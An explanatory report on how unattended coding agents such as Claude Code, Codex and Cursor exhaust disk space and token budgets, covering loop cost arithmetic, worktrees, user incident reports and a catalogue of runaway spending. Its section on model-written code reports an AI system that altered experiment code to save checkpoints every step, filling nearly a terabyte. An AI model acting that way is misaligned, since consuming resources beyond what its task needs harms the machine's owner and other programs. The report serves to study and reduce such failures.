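# Resource exhaustion by unattended coding agents: disk space, token spending and quotas

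## How coding agents use up disk space and tokens

A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Developers can watch the agent work or leave it running alone for hours or overnight. In an unattended run, no person watches or approves individual steps, and the agent continues until it finishes, fails or reaches a limit.

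Every time a coding agent runs, it uses disk space on the machine where it works. It also uses tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) by which providers measure and bill model use. A run exhausts resources when it fills the disk, uses up an account's allowance or produces a bill that the owner never meant to pay. Enough ordinary steps can cause this, even without an attacker or a destructive command.

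### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so a surrounding program does that on its behalf, in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex, and Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of Claude Code, gives nearly the same one:

1. The program assembles the context, which is all the text that it will send to the model: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request.
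2. The model processes the context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests.
3. The program executes the tool call and appends the request and its result to the context.
4. The program sends the whole context, now longer, back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces output with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives the example of a user who wants one failing test fixed. The model reads the test file, reads the file under test, makes an edit, runs the test suite, and writes a short summary. These five steps take five requests to the model, and each request contains the entire conversation up to that point.

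Token use depends as much on when the loop stops as on the re-sending. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, and the basic cycle does not check whether recent commands brought the task closer to completion. Anthropic warns that without limits, the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, which can take a long time on an open-ended prompt such as "improve this codebase". A run that keeps taking steps without advancing the task is a runaway loop. A test that cannot pass because it needs a database that isn't installed on the machine, for example, could start one.

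### How the token count grows

Suppose the starting context holds c tokens and each step adds d tokens. The first request then sends c tokens, the second sends c + d, the third c + 2d, and the Nth sends c + (N−1)d. Adding these up gives the total input over N steps:

total input tokens = N·c + d·N(N−1)/2

The first term grows linearly with the number of steps and the second roughly quadratically, so the second dominates in a long run.

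For example, an agent that starts with a context of 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step sends 11.9 million tokens over 100 steps, of which 2.0 million are the starting context and 9.9 million are the accumulated history. Over 200 steps it sends 43.8 million, with 4.0 million from the starting context and 39.8 million from the history, so doubling the steps uses about 3.7 times the tokens. In the 100-step run, the context at the last step is only 218,000 tokens long, and the other 11.7 million tokens sent are repeats.

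A starting context of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step seem somewhat high for a simple project. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the context holds 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The source files that the agent then reads take between 1,100 and 2,400 tokens each, and the output of a test run takes 1,200. The amount added per step affects the total much more than the starting context does. Halving it to 1,000 lowers the 100-step total from 11.9 million to just under 7 million tokens, while reducing only the starting context to 7,850 lowers the total from 11.9 million to 10.7 million. Long command output can therefore add many tokens over a session. In Anthropic's example, a test runner that prints 400 passing tests, one line each, adds 400 lines to every remaining request of the session.

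Bolin, who works on Codex at OpenAI, acknowledges that the loop is "quadratic" in the amount of data it sends. Codex re-sends everything so that each request is self-contained, which among other things makes it simpler to serve customers who do not let OpenAI keep their data.

Since the growth comes from accumulated history, shorter runs avoid much of it. Two separate runs of 100 steps send 23.8 million tokens in total, compared with 43.8 million for a single run of 200. Agents can get some of the same benefit by starting subagents, which each do part of the task in their own context. In Anthropic's simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files but adds only a 420-token result to the main conversation. The subagent also uses tokens to run its own loop, with its own starting context, and may have to re-read files that the main agent has already seen. Running several agents at once multiplies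 the total. Anthropic says its agent teams use roughly seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members work in planning mode.

### What caching and summarising change

Most of each request repeats the one before it. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse its stored computation for those tokens and process only the rest. This technique, called prompt caching, lowers the price of the repeated tokens, but the program still sends them and the provider still counts them.

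The price difference is large. In the price list of Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens for the model Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 at the base rate. Writing a million tokens into a cache that lasts five minutes costs $5, and reading a million back costs $0.20. Applying these prices to the example above, and assuming that every request after the first finds its history in the cache, gives the following input costs:

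| Steps | Context at last step | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million | $47.60 | $3.43 |
| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million | $175.20 | $10.77 |
| 400 | 818,000 | 167.6 million | $670.40 | $37.45 |

(Output tokens come on top. Each costs five times as much as an uncached input token, but a typical step produces only a few hundred.)

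Caching makes the 400-step run about eighteen times cheaper, but each doubling of the number of steps still more than triples the cost, as the last column shows. Bolin describes the computation needed to run the model as "linear rather than quadratic" when the cache works. The bill still has a quadratic term, with a much smaller coefficient, if the customer pays even a small fee for every re-read token. Subscribers do not see these prices, but the same requests count against their allowance.

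The discount also depends on timing. By default, Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes from the start of the latest request that used it. If an agent launches a ten-minute build, the cache expires before the result arrives, and the next request has to write the entire context again. At the hundredth step of the example, that request costs about $1.09 instead of 5 cents. If every step involved a slow build, 100 steps would cost $59.50, more than they would without caching. A one-hour cache avoids most of this expense, but writing to it costs more.

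Token counts for a run are easy to misread because Anthropic's interface reports cached reads, cache writes and remaining input in three separate fields. The input_tokens field covers only the remaining input. In the 100-step example, nearly all of the 11.9 million tokens would appear under cached reads. A total that omits cached reads would be about one-fiftieth of the number of tokens the model received, though it would be less misleading as a guide to cost.

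Summarising, which both companies call compaction, does reduce the number of tokens sent. When the context approaches a threshold, the program replaces the older conversation with a summary. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is 12% as long as the conversation it replaces. If the example run compacts at that ratio each time its context reaches 200,000 tokens, 200 steps send about 22 million tokens instead of 43.8 million, including the tokens used to read the long context twice to summarise it. Because no request can exceed the threshold, the total now rises in proportion to the number of steps, by about 120,000 tokens per step.

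Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call. Without compaction, a long run would eventually reach that limit and stop. Automatic compaction removes this accidental limit, which makes very long tasks possible but also lets a runaway loop in an unattended run continue using tokens at a steady rate indefinitely.

### Worktrees and the disk

Disk use has a different cause. Most software projects keep their code in Git, which records every version of every file. A Git repository consists of this history, usually stored in a directory named .git, and a checkout, which is the copy of one version's files that programmers and their tools read and edit. A worktree is an extra checkout of the same repository in its own directory.

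Developers give parallel agents separate worktrees because two agents in one directory interfere with each other. One may change a file while the other is testing it, and neither can tell which of them broke the code. With separate worktrees, one session can build a feature while another fixes a bug, as Anthropic's Claude Code documentation explains. Git has offered worktrees since 2015, but according to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* most developers had never heard of them until AI tools led people to run many sessions in parallel. Worktrees are now becoming the default. Claude Code does not let a background session edit the main checkout until the session has entered a worktree, unless the user changes that setting, and GitHub's Copilot app creates a new worktree for each session by default.

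A worktree is cheaper than a full copy of the repository because it shares the stored history. Git's manual describes a new worktree as sharing everything with the repository except a few files specific to that directory, such as the record of which version is checked out. But that describes Git's own data. The worktree also needs:

- its own copy of the tracked files, meaning the files whose versions Git records;
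- usually its own dependencies, the outside libraries that the project needs in order to run;
- usually its own build output, such as compiled programs and the caches that speed up the next build.

Developers usually tell Git to ignore dependencies and build output, so a new worktree starts without them. The agent then has to install and build everything again before it can run any tests. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, part of the Codex documentation, warns that worktrees "can take up a lot of disk space" for this reason.

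Consider a project with 0.5 GB of tracked files, 1.5 GB of dependencies and 3 GB of build output. Twenty worktrees need 20 × 5 = 100 GB. Somebody who looked only at the size of the tracked files would expect 10 GB and be wrong by a factor of ten. The error is an easy one to make, because creating a worktree takes up only the 0.5 GB at first, and the other 4.5 GB arrive later through commands that look like routine preparation. On a laptop with 150 GB free, the thirtieth such worktree fills the disk. (The ratio varies between projects. Some package managers link to one shared store of libraries instead of copying them, and a project in a language without a compilation step may have little build output.)

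Worktrees also accumulate, because they are created automatically but someone has to decide whether to delete them. A worktree may contain work that exists nowhere else, so Git by default refuses to remove one with uncommitted changes. Products have their own clean-up rules, but these don't cover every case. For example, Anthropic notes that Claude Code does not clean up worktrees from non-interactive runs, because those runs have no exit prompt where it could ask the user.

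Logs and saved command output also take up disk space. A program under test produces logs, and a team that runs a separate copy of its application for each agent gets logs from every copy. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a setup at OpenAI in which each worktree has its own instance of the application, with its own logs and performance data. The system deletes the logs and data when the task ends. Some measures that save tokens use more disk space. When a command prints more than 30,000 characters, Claude Code saves the output to a file and puts only a short preview in the context. This normally works very well, but a command that prints gigabytes in a loop may then use few tokens and a lot of disk space.

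### What a person would normally stop

In an attended run, a person provides the check on progress that the loop lacks. They notice the same error coming back a fourth time, wonder why the agent is installing the same libraries again, or get a low-disk warning from the operating system. Anthropic advises users to press Escape as soon as Claude heads in the wrong direction. This takes little expertise, since the person only has to remember what happened ten minutes ago and have a rough idea of the resources the task should need.

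Unattended runs remove this check for long stretches. Lopopolo reports that single Codex runs regularly last more than six hours on one task, "often while the humans are sleeping". *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a deliberate stress test in which an agent worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption and used about 13 million tokens.

A session can consume tokens while it has no work to do. A scheduled task in Claude Code runs at a set interval and sends the session's full context each time. Suppose a developer leaves a session with 150,000 tokens of context open overnight, with a task that checks something every ten minutes. Over eight hours, the task runs 48 times and sends at least 7.2 million tokens. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, this costs about $36 with the default five-minute cache, because every check misses the cache, and less than $3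 with a one-hour cache.

Even a user who is watching a coding agent may not notice how much it consumes, because the screen shows little of it. In Anthropic's simulation, the user sees a single line for a file read that adds 2,400 tokens to the context. People also stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, people caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The test concerned dangerous commands, not wasteful ones, so it is only indirect evidence about resource use. Still, a person who approves a plainly dangerous command by reflex will probably approve another installation of the same libraries.

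Auto mode replaces those prompts with an automated check of each action, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic built the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Rereading a file or creating a twentieth worktree fits none of those descriptions, so a check aimed at harmful single actions is unlikely to catch the waste that comes from repeating them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but a runaway loop of permitted commands never triggers that rule.

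### Finite and metered resources

There is little sign of trouble until a disk is nearly full, and then writes begin to fail for the agent and every other program that stores data on it. A database may stop, or an editor may fail to save a file. The failure is abrupt and can be disruptive, but the disk's capacity limits how much space the agent can use.

Model use through a pay-as-you-go account is metered. The provider charges for each request, and the service keeps working however high the bill gets. No failure alerts the owner, so spending continues until the run ends or a limit stops it. Subscriptions fall between metered accounts and finite resources such as disk space. On its team and enterprise plans, Anthropic gives each member an allowance that resets over five-hour and weekly windows, and an agent that uses it up has to wait, much as it would with a full disk. But an organisation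 can also turn on usage credits, which let members continue past the allowance at extra cost, and that additional use is metered.

A quota limits how much of a resource a user, directory, process or account may consume, so it can stop agents before they use up the available disk space or tokens. Quotas can be soft or hard. A soft limit triggers a warning or starts a grace period but lets consumption continue, while a hard limit makes the system refuse further consumption. With a soft limit of 80 GB and a hard limit of 100 GB, the agents in the worktree example would trigger a warning when they completed the sixteenth worktree and would fail when they first tried to write to a twenty-first.

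A soft limit works only if somebody reads the warning or another program acts on it, and a warning emailed during an unattended overnight run is likely to go unread. A hard limit works without anyone watching, but it may interrupt useful work. Hard limits are also more difficult to build for tokens than for disk space, because an operating system can refuse a write before it happens, while the exact price of a model's response is unknown until the response is complete. Anthropic's SDK therefore compares spending with the budget after each response arrives, so the final amount can exceed the budget.

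A limit on one resource does not protect the other, and a full disk may add to the token bill. When a write fails, the agent program receives an error message and appends it to the context like any other result, unless the program itself crashes for lack of space. The model may then request a clean-up or the same write again, and each attempt sends the whole conversation to the model again.

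## User reports of agents filling disks

Most accounts of full disks come from users who ran short of space, looked for the cause and posted their findings on a company's forum or bug tracker. They found that worktrees, saved command output, build caches or logs had taken up the space. Usually the agent program had created these files during ordinary work and failed to delete them. In a few cases the model may have written the code that produced them.

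### Worktrees

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. In *Windows: Request to disable automatic worktree creation*, a thread on its support forum, a user running a December 2025 version describes work on a robotics codebase of about 2 GB. During one 20-minute session, Cursor created two worktrees, five minutes apart. One took up 8.5 GB and the other 1.32 GB. Another 22, taking up an estimated 140 GB, had accumulated over about a week before the user noticed them.

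The user thought each worktree duplicated the whole repository, but that alone would not explain a worktree more than four times the size of the codebase. Dependencies and build output probably account for much of the rest, though the user did not list the worktree's contents.

A Cursor employee replied that the worktrees belong to a feature that runs several agents or models in parallel. Cursor keeps up to 20 worktrees per workspace by default, so the employee suspected that the automatic clean-up was failing. The thread ends with the employee's request for logs. Even working clean-up would have left 20 worktrees, or about 127 GB at the average size in the user's report, because the limit is on their number, not their size. The fault seems to lie with Cursor, which created the worktrees automatically, as nothing in the thread suggests that a model asked for them.

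Interrupted runs leave worktrees behind too. *Agent Worktree Cleanup*, the documentation for a clean-up script, mentions more than 145 abandoned worktrees after one day of heavy subagent use. When a crash, a timeout or a user stops a session early, the worktree stays on disk along with a lock file that can block Git from removing it. The documentation gives no sizes, but based on the earlier worked example, 145 worktrees would need about 73 GB if they held only tracked files, and about 725 GB if every subagent had installed dependencies and run a build. In *Antigravity Worktree Feature Issues*, a user of Google's Antigravity also complains about abandoned folders, without giving sizes.

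### Saved command output

Claude Code saves the output of subagents and background tasks in a temporary directory. In February 2026, a user reported that one research-heavy session had left 537 GB of these files in a day and filled a 2 TB disk. It was one of at least six such emergencies on that machine in 30 days. Another user found 107 GB spread over about 50 session directories after running several sessions at once for a few days.

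A proposed patch, *Fix: Task .output files grow unbounded and are never cleaned up*, mentions reports of single files between 271 GB and 1 TB and traces the problem to two bugs. Claude Code holds a task's output in memory until it reaches about 8 MB, then starts appending to a file. The first bug is that the file has no maximum size. The second is that Claude Code calls its function for deleting the file only for foreground tasks, so a background task's output stays on disk after the task has finished.

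According to a comment also cited in the patch, the growth was about 2 GB per minute when users had attached hooks, small programs that run automatically at certain points in a session. At that rate, a file would reach 1 TB overnight, in a little over eight hours.

Ordinary programs wrote nearly all of this data. The model can't have generated it, because at roughly four bytes per token, 537 GB of text would be about 134 billion tokens, some ten thousand times what the 25-hour Codex run described earlier used. The model did start the tasks, and starting fewer would have filled the disk more slowly, but the missing size limit and the skipped deletion are software faults. The diagnosis is plausible but rests on reading the compiled code of version 2.1.76, from early 2026, and later versions may handle these files differently.

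### Build caches

Cursor runs agents' commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that redirects build tools' caches to its own directory. In another thread on Cursor's forum, *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB*, a user reports that this caused two development containers, isolated environments that hold a project's tools, to grow to 1.08 TB and 160 GB by June 2026. The user's Mac had a 2 TB disk.

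The larger container held 264 cache directories, the oldest from mid-February. Most contained Rust build output, and 98% of the data was more than a week old. The user had already cleaned the project folder, but this freed almost no space because the caches were elsewhere in the container. Deleting the caches shrank the two containers to 15.1 GB and 3.9 GB, and both still worked.

A Cursor employee called this "a real bug on our side" and promised to have the team track the missing clean-up. In *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, a thread from August and September 2026, users were still reporting problems with the same directory. One found 891 GB in it after getting a warning that their Mac's 2 TB drive was almost full. Cursor staff again acknowledged the problem but had no timeline for a fix.

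The agents in these cases seem to have done little wrong, since a careful programmer also runs a build after each change. The builds used so much disk space because Cursor kept old cache directories and, in many cases, created a full set of build output in a new one. Another user in the later thread pointed out that the project already had a build directory Cursor could have reused. Cursor's extra copy took 40 GB.

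Responsibility is less clear in a reply to *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The writer had been testing a setup of five Docker containers that was rebuilt for every test run, and Docker's build cache reached about 0.5 TB. The writer does not say whether they or Codex chose to rebuild it each time. If Codex did, both the model's choice and Docker's retention of build data contributed.

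### Logs, and the difference between lost space and drive wear

Codex records its own activity in a database file on the user's machine. In the first half of 2026, it logged at the most detailed level available, including opened files and raw network messages. Users who set the usual option to record only warnings still got the detailed log.

The best-known report is 1996fanrui's *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year*. According to the hardware news site Notebookcheck, the user's drive had taken about 37 TB of writes in 21 days, which extrapolates to the 640 TB a year in the title.

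The log file was far smaller than 37 TB because Codex deleted old entries as it added new ones, and the database reused the space. Anyone checking free space would have seen nothing unusual. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cites a 15-second period in which Codex inserted 36,211 rows while the file stayed the same size.

Writing this much data wears out a solid-state drive, because its memory cells tolerate a limited number of rewrites. Manufacturers therefore rate each drive for a total amount of written data, typically about 600 TB for a 1 TB consumer model. At 640 TB a year, such a drive would pass that rating in about eleven months.

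That is close to a worst case, because the machine ran Codex around the clock and a drive's write counter includes every other program's writes. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), in *OpenAI Codex桌面端被曝月消耗150GB流量和5TB硬盘写入量*, cites another user's figure of 4.8 TB in a month with Codex left open in the background. At that rate the same drive would take about ten years to reach its rated write limit.

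A drive can keep working after it passes its rating. *16-year-old SATA II SSD survives 1 petabyte of writes* (Liu, 2026) describes a drive that had outlasted its rating 25 times over. This was a single old drive, and its type of memory is generally more durable than what most consumer drives now use, so the margin may be smaller today. The blog post reports finding no public case of a drive failing because of the Codex bug.

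The post also says the log won't fill a disk, which is too strong. It mentions a user whose database reached 27 GB before they compacted it to 73 MB, and the person who started the OpenAI forum thread complained that the log constantly filled the disk. The forum user wrote a script to delete one of the database's auxiliary files and stop Codex so the system would release the space. The disk likely filled because the database appends changes to this file first and cannot start reusing it while another process is still reading older data.

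A user had reported the heavy writing on April 10, 2026, and measured it at 5 to 16 MiB per second. OpenAI merged a fix on June 22, the day the story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and version 0.142.0 reportedly cut log writes by about 85%. The Windows desktop version still had the problem a day later. This was a software fault, with no sign of a bad choice by the model.

Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026) describes a bug in which Claude Code logged every operation that took longer than 75 milliseconds. As the log grew, writing to it began to take longer than that, so each slow write produced another entry. One user's debug folder reached 42 GB in seven days. The article also mentions another user whose file history, the record Claude Code keeps of file changes, took up 300 GB.

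Crash records can also use a lot of disk space. In *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit*, Jolg42 counted 54,504 files totalling 4.9 GB after one day. The files came in pairs, so Codex was saving a crash record about every three seconds.

### When the model writes the code that fills the disk

The clearest example of a model's own choice using up disk space predates today's coding agents. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning experiments, edits the code and runs it. In one run, the system changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the trained model's parameters, after every update step. Training involves many thousands of steps, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. The cause was the code the model had written rather than a clean-up bug, and the researchers had put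 few restrictions on the environment.

In a smaller case, a user blamed Claude Code for writing a program that logged inside a tight loop, with no working limit on the number of log files (asgare, 2025, *Infinite Winston Logger Loop Causing CPU 100% and File Explosion*). The program produced five files of 5.2 MB each in a minute, and the user had to force it to stop twice. At that rate, it would have written about 37 GB a day. Claude Code may not have written the program, because the report also attributes the problem to "some code I wrote", which could be the user's words or text copied from Claude.

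As far as the model could tell from its context, both programs could have run normally. Saving a checkpoint or writing a log entry is not a mistake in itself. To notice the problem, the model would have needed to multiply the size of one write by the number of writes, or check the free space while the program ran.

### Do worktrees matter less than output and caches?

The largest totals did come from output and caches. A comparison of how fast the files accumulated gives a different order:

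| What filled the disk | Tool | Reported size | Time taken | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task output | Claude Code | 537 GB | about a day | 537 GB |
| Worktrees | Cursor | about 140 GB | about a week | 20 GB |
| Build caches | Cursor | 1.08 TB | nearly four months | 9.5 GB |
| Debug log | Claude Code | 42 GB | 7 days | 6 GB |
| Crash records | Codex | 4.9 GB | one day | 4.9 GB |

The build caches grew half as fast as the worktrees but ended up almost eight times as large, mainly because they sat inside a container where the user didn't find them for months. The other user discovered the worktrees after a week. At 20 GB a day, the worktrees would have passed 2 TB if they had gone unnoticed for as long as the caches.

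The categories also overlap, because worktrees hold build output too. If Cursor had left each build's output inside a worktree instead of redirecting it, the same gigabytes would have counted as worktree data. So these reports don't show that worktrees are harmless.

For an unattended run, how fast files grow matters more than their final size. Only the task output grew fast enough to fill a large, mostly empty disk overnight. At the rates in the table, worktrees and caches would take weeks or months, and they accumulated on machines that their owners used every day. Watching the agent's steps would have done little to help those owners, because the agent's screen does not show the places where the files were growing.

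### What a full disk breaks

The damage from a full disk depends on how each program handles a failed write. A program that writes straight into an existing file may save only part of the data. If it empties the old file first, as many simple programs do, the user can be left with a blank or half-written settings file. Safer programs write the new version to a temporary file and replace the old file only when the write is complete, so a failed write leaves the old version intact.

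Git protects its stored history in much the same way, so a full disk can make a commit fail but shouldn't normally damage earlier commits. A failed commit matters in an unattended run because the agent's latest work then exists only as uncommitted files in one worktree. Damaged settings and failed commits are well-known risks of a full disk, although none of the users above reported either.

Users did report other failures. The Claude Code user with 107 GB of output said other tools stopped working until somebody cleared the space by hand. On one Linux machine, Cursor's cache took up most of a small area reserved for temporary files, and shell commands began to fail even though the main disk had 388 GB free. The error message was about failing to create a temporary file, which looked unrelated to Cursor. An agent that gets this message may well look for a mistake in its own command.

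Clearing the disk in a hurry can do more harm than the full disk did. The Cursor user on Windows deleted the entire worktrees folder with a forced command, and the Cursor employee confirmed this was the correct workaround. Deleting the folder directly bypasses Git's default protection for uncommitted changes, so any work an agent had not yet committed would be lost. Deleting build caches is much safer because the tools can recreate them.

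### How common these incidents are

These reports cannot establish how often coding agents fill disks. Users whose disks are fine have no reason to post, and no report gives the number of people who ran the same version without trouble. The reported sizes are also likely to be unusually large, since someone who loses 5 GB may never notice.

Few reports cover machines that had shown no problem. One comes from Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Anthropic's products. In July 2026, an employee who uses these tools daily found 2.8 MB of Claude Code debug logs and 12 MB of file history, compared with the 42 GB and 300 GB in the bug reports. One machine at a reseller is weak evidence about the average user, but it does show that regular use can occur without runaway growth.

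The number of reports is also a poor guide, because it depends on publicity. The Codex log got little attention in April and a great deal in June, but the underlying fault was the same. Even people who search for reports can miss some. The Classmethod article lists no reported disk problem for Cursor, although a user had posted about the terabyte of build caches on Cursor's forum the month before.

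Users can also blame the wrong program. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, looked through a 442 GB cache folder and found that Codex accounted for 1.7 GB of it. Files from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took up 357 GB, and the Python package manager uv took up another 82.5 GB. A coding agent may have requested some of those downloads, but folder sizes don't show whether one did. An investigator would need a record of which process wrote each file and whether an agent started that process.

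## A catalogue of runaway token spending

Overspending on tokens leaves only a bill or a usage page as evidence, whereas a full disk leaves folders that can be measured. If the fault seems to lie in an open-source tool, the user may describe it in an issue, a public report or request on the project's GitHub page. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gathers such reports into a catalogue of 110 entries. Khan, an independent researcher, also built and tested software for enforcing budgets, but the catalogue's evidence of how overspending happens does not depend on that software.

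### From search results to 63 incidents

Khan started with GitHub projects that were tagged as agent software, used Python, TypeScript or Rust, and had at least 1,000 stars. Khan kept those that offered a budget, cost or token-limit setting, or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. This left 21 projects.

Khan then searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and examined 167 candidates. To qualify, a report needed only one of three things: a stated loss or multiplication of tokens, a specific description of how the failure happened, or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. (Maintainers are the people who run a project.) The 110 that qualified consist of:

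- 63 confirmed incidents, in which a user reported reproducible symptoms of overspending;
- 28 gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, without a user's report of an overrun;
- 14 requests for a budget feature that the project lacked;
- 5 borderline cases.

The 167 candidates had already gone through some filtering. For the first batch, keyword queries returned about 950 results, a language model filtered them for relevance, and Khan kept 76. For the second, Khan searched by hand and kept 33, about 83% of the results. The share of candidates that qualified is therefore a poor measure of how many cost complaints are genuine. Khan dates the batches to summer and autumn 2025, but that can't be quite right, because 15 entries date from January to April 2026.

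Khan calls the 63 cases "production incidents", but the definition does not require a system in real use. It requires a dollar amount only where the reporter gave one, and few did. *Token Budget Overruns* (2026), a blog post about the catalogue, wrongly says that every incident has a documented loss, and it lists eight failure groups that are not Khan's.

Only 11 of the catalogue's 110 entries involve coding agents. Aider has six, Claude Code and gpt-engineer have two each, and Codex has one. The LangChain family of toolkits has 33, and Mastra, a similar toolkit, has 17. Developers use these toolkits to build agents of all kinds, so the catalogue is better evidence about agent software in general than about coding agents. Closed-source products such as Cursor are missing.

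### How far two raters agreed

A second rater, Zahid Hussain, labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries that both raters labeled the same way, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

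The raters labelled each case as one of four types: a bug that the project had fixed, an unfixed bug, a feature request, or a case that depended on how a maintainer framed the problem. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. There are more than 110 ratings because the sample kept three for entries that Khan later renumbered. With chance agreement of about 35%, kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.837, which is high.

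But this score does not show that 63 is the right count of confirmed incidents. Khan's final labels mark 82 entries as bugs, 27 fixed and 55 unfixed, so at least 19 of them must have been left out. Choosing which entries to include was a separate editorial judgement that no agreement score covers. Khan acknowledges that the count depends partly on convention, because a complaint that a tool can't limit spending could be an unfixed bug or a feature request. Agreement was lowest for feature requests, at 0.727.

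For the mechanism, meaning how the tokens were wasted, kappa was only 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55). If the second rater used each of the eight groups about as often as Khan did, they would agree by chance on about 16% of entries, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean they chose the same group for only about 53%. Many of the disagreements are over reports that fit more than one group. For example, one user asked for a way to turn off retries after a timeout because the software ignored the existing setting, so the report describes both a retry problem and a dropped setting.

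The paper also contradicts itself about this second score. Khan reports it, then says a few sentences later that nobody had rated the mechanisms a second time, leaving that for future work. The later statement is probably left over from an earlier draft. Either way, the groups are useful for describing what can go wrong, but their exact sizes mean little.

### The eight mechanism groups

The counts below cover all 110 entries, including feature requests, so they are not counts of confirmed incidents.

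| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | The software keeps repeating a step that fails or never counts as finished |
| Missing cost visibility | 22 | 9 | Token counts or costs are absent or wrong |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 | Requests carry more and more text |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Khan gives no definition |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 | The software has no working cap on total spending |
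| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 | Agents start others, and their combined use gets out of control |
| Dropped settings | 6 | 3 | The software ignores an option meant for the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | Media files take up far more tokens than expected |

Some of these mechanisms use tokens, while others only stop people from noticing or limiting the use. A retry loop in a tool with a broken cost display and no spending cap would fit three groups, so the raters, unsurprisingly, often disagreed. They agreed well on missing cost visibility (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), perhaps because both are easy to recognise from a complaint.

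Context growth caused the largest single call. In Mastra, an extra model that recorded observations about the agent's work received up to two million tokens in one call when the agent used many tools. Shortening the record of earlier steps limits this growth, but the agent may then carry on without a fact it needs. A maintainer of smolagents, a toolkit from Hugging Face, said the project had decided against shortening the record because "that would introduce silent errors".

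Media files can be expensive because some software inserts an image into the context as a long string of characters. In one LangChain report, a single image came to 254,201 tokens.

Khan presents a race condition as the pattern behind all 11 entries in the delegation group. Suppose $2 remains in a shared budget and three subagents each want to make a call costing $1.50. If all three check the balance before any of them records its spending, each sees $2, and together they spend $4.50. The catalogue's one Codex entry doesn't fit this pattern. Codex kept counting finished subagents as active until it could not start new ones, which might stall a task but isn't a race over money.

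The 13 entries under "storage amplification" should not count as evidence about disk space. Nothing in the paper suggests that the category concerns full disks, and none of the incidents that Khan describes involves a disk. Some of the entries may concern databases that store text as lists of numbers, because one of the search terms was "embedding dimension". Another is a 2023 request for gpt-engineer to record how many tokens it used.

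### The $235 summarising loop

One of the two Claude Code entries concerns compaction. Summarising the conversation normally saves tokens, but it can turn into a loop, as Anthropic's documentation now explains:

1. The context approaches its limit, and Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary.
2. A large file or command output enters the context and fills it again.
3. Claude Code compacts again, the same material comes back, and the cycle repeats.

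The user spent $235 in four days. Khan does not establish that an oversized file was the cause, and other problems can have the same effect. In the second Claude Code entry, compaction reportedly left only 4 to 6% of the context free, so a few ordinary steps were enough to trigger it again.

A loop like this can be expensive without being fast. Take a context of 200,000 tokens, a summary 12% as long, and the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier. Re-reading the cached conversation costs $0.04, generating a 24,000-token summary costs $0.48, and writing the refilled context to the cache costs $1.00. That makes $1.52 per cycle. The user's $59 a day would correspond to about 39 cycles, fewer than two an hour. (The user's model and prices were different, and some of the $235 may have paid for useful work, so this is only a rough guide.)

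Anthropic fixed the bug two days after the report. Khan also extrapolates the spending to about $1,760 a month, but that assumes the user would have let it continue that long.

The second entry's thread links to at least ten other reports of the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025. Reports continued after the fix in October, so either the fix was incomplete or the loop had several causes. Claude Code now stops when the context has refilled immediately several times in a row, and shows an error message about "thrashing". This checks for progress in one specific kind of runaway loop.

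### The loss of about $2,150

The largest loss in the catalogue comes from Danswer, an open-source tool for asking questions about a company's documents. In 2024, a user posted a "word of warning" after spending about €2,000, or $2,150, within a few days. The user seems to have deployed Danswer with a paid model account and no spending cap, and to have noticed only when most of the money had gone. Khan places the case in the group with no budget feature.

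The catalogue gives almost no further detail and does not record what the calls were for. Danswer could have been stuck in a loop or working through a large collection of documents as the user had asked. A spending cap would have limited the loss in either case. Developers can also fix the fault that causes a loop, while a large job needs a cost estimate before it starts.

This loss is nine times the size of the Claude Code case and dominates the catalogue's dollar total. Khan rightly treats it as a single observation. It involves no coding agent, so it is weak evidence of what a coding agent left alone overnight is likely to cost.

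### Collecting only failures

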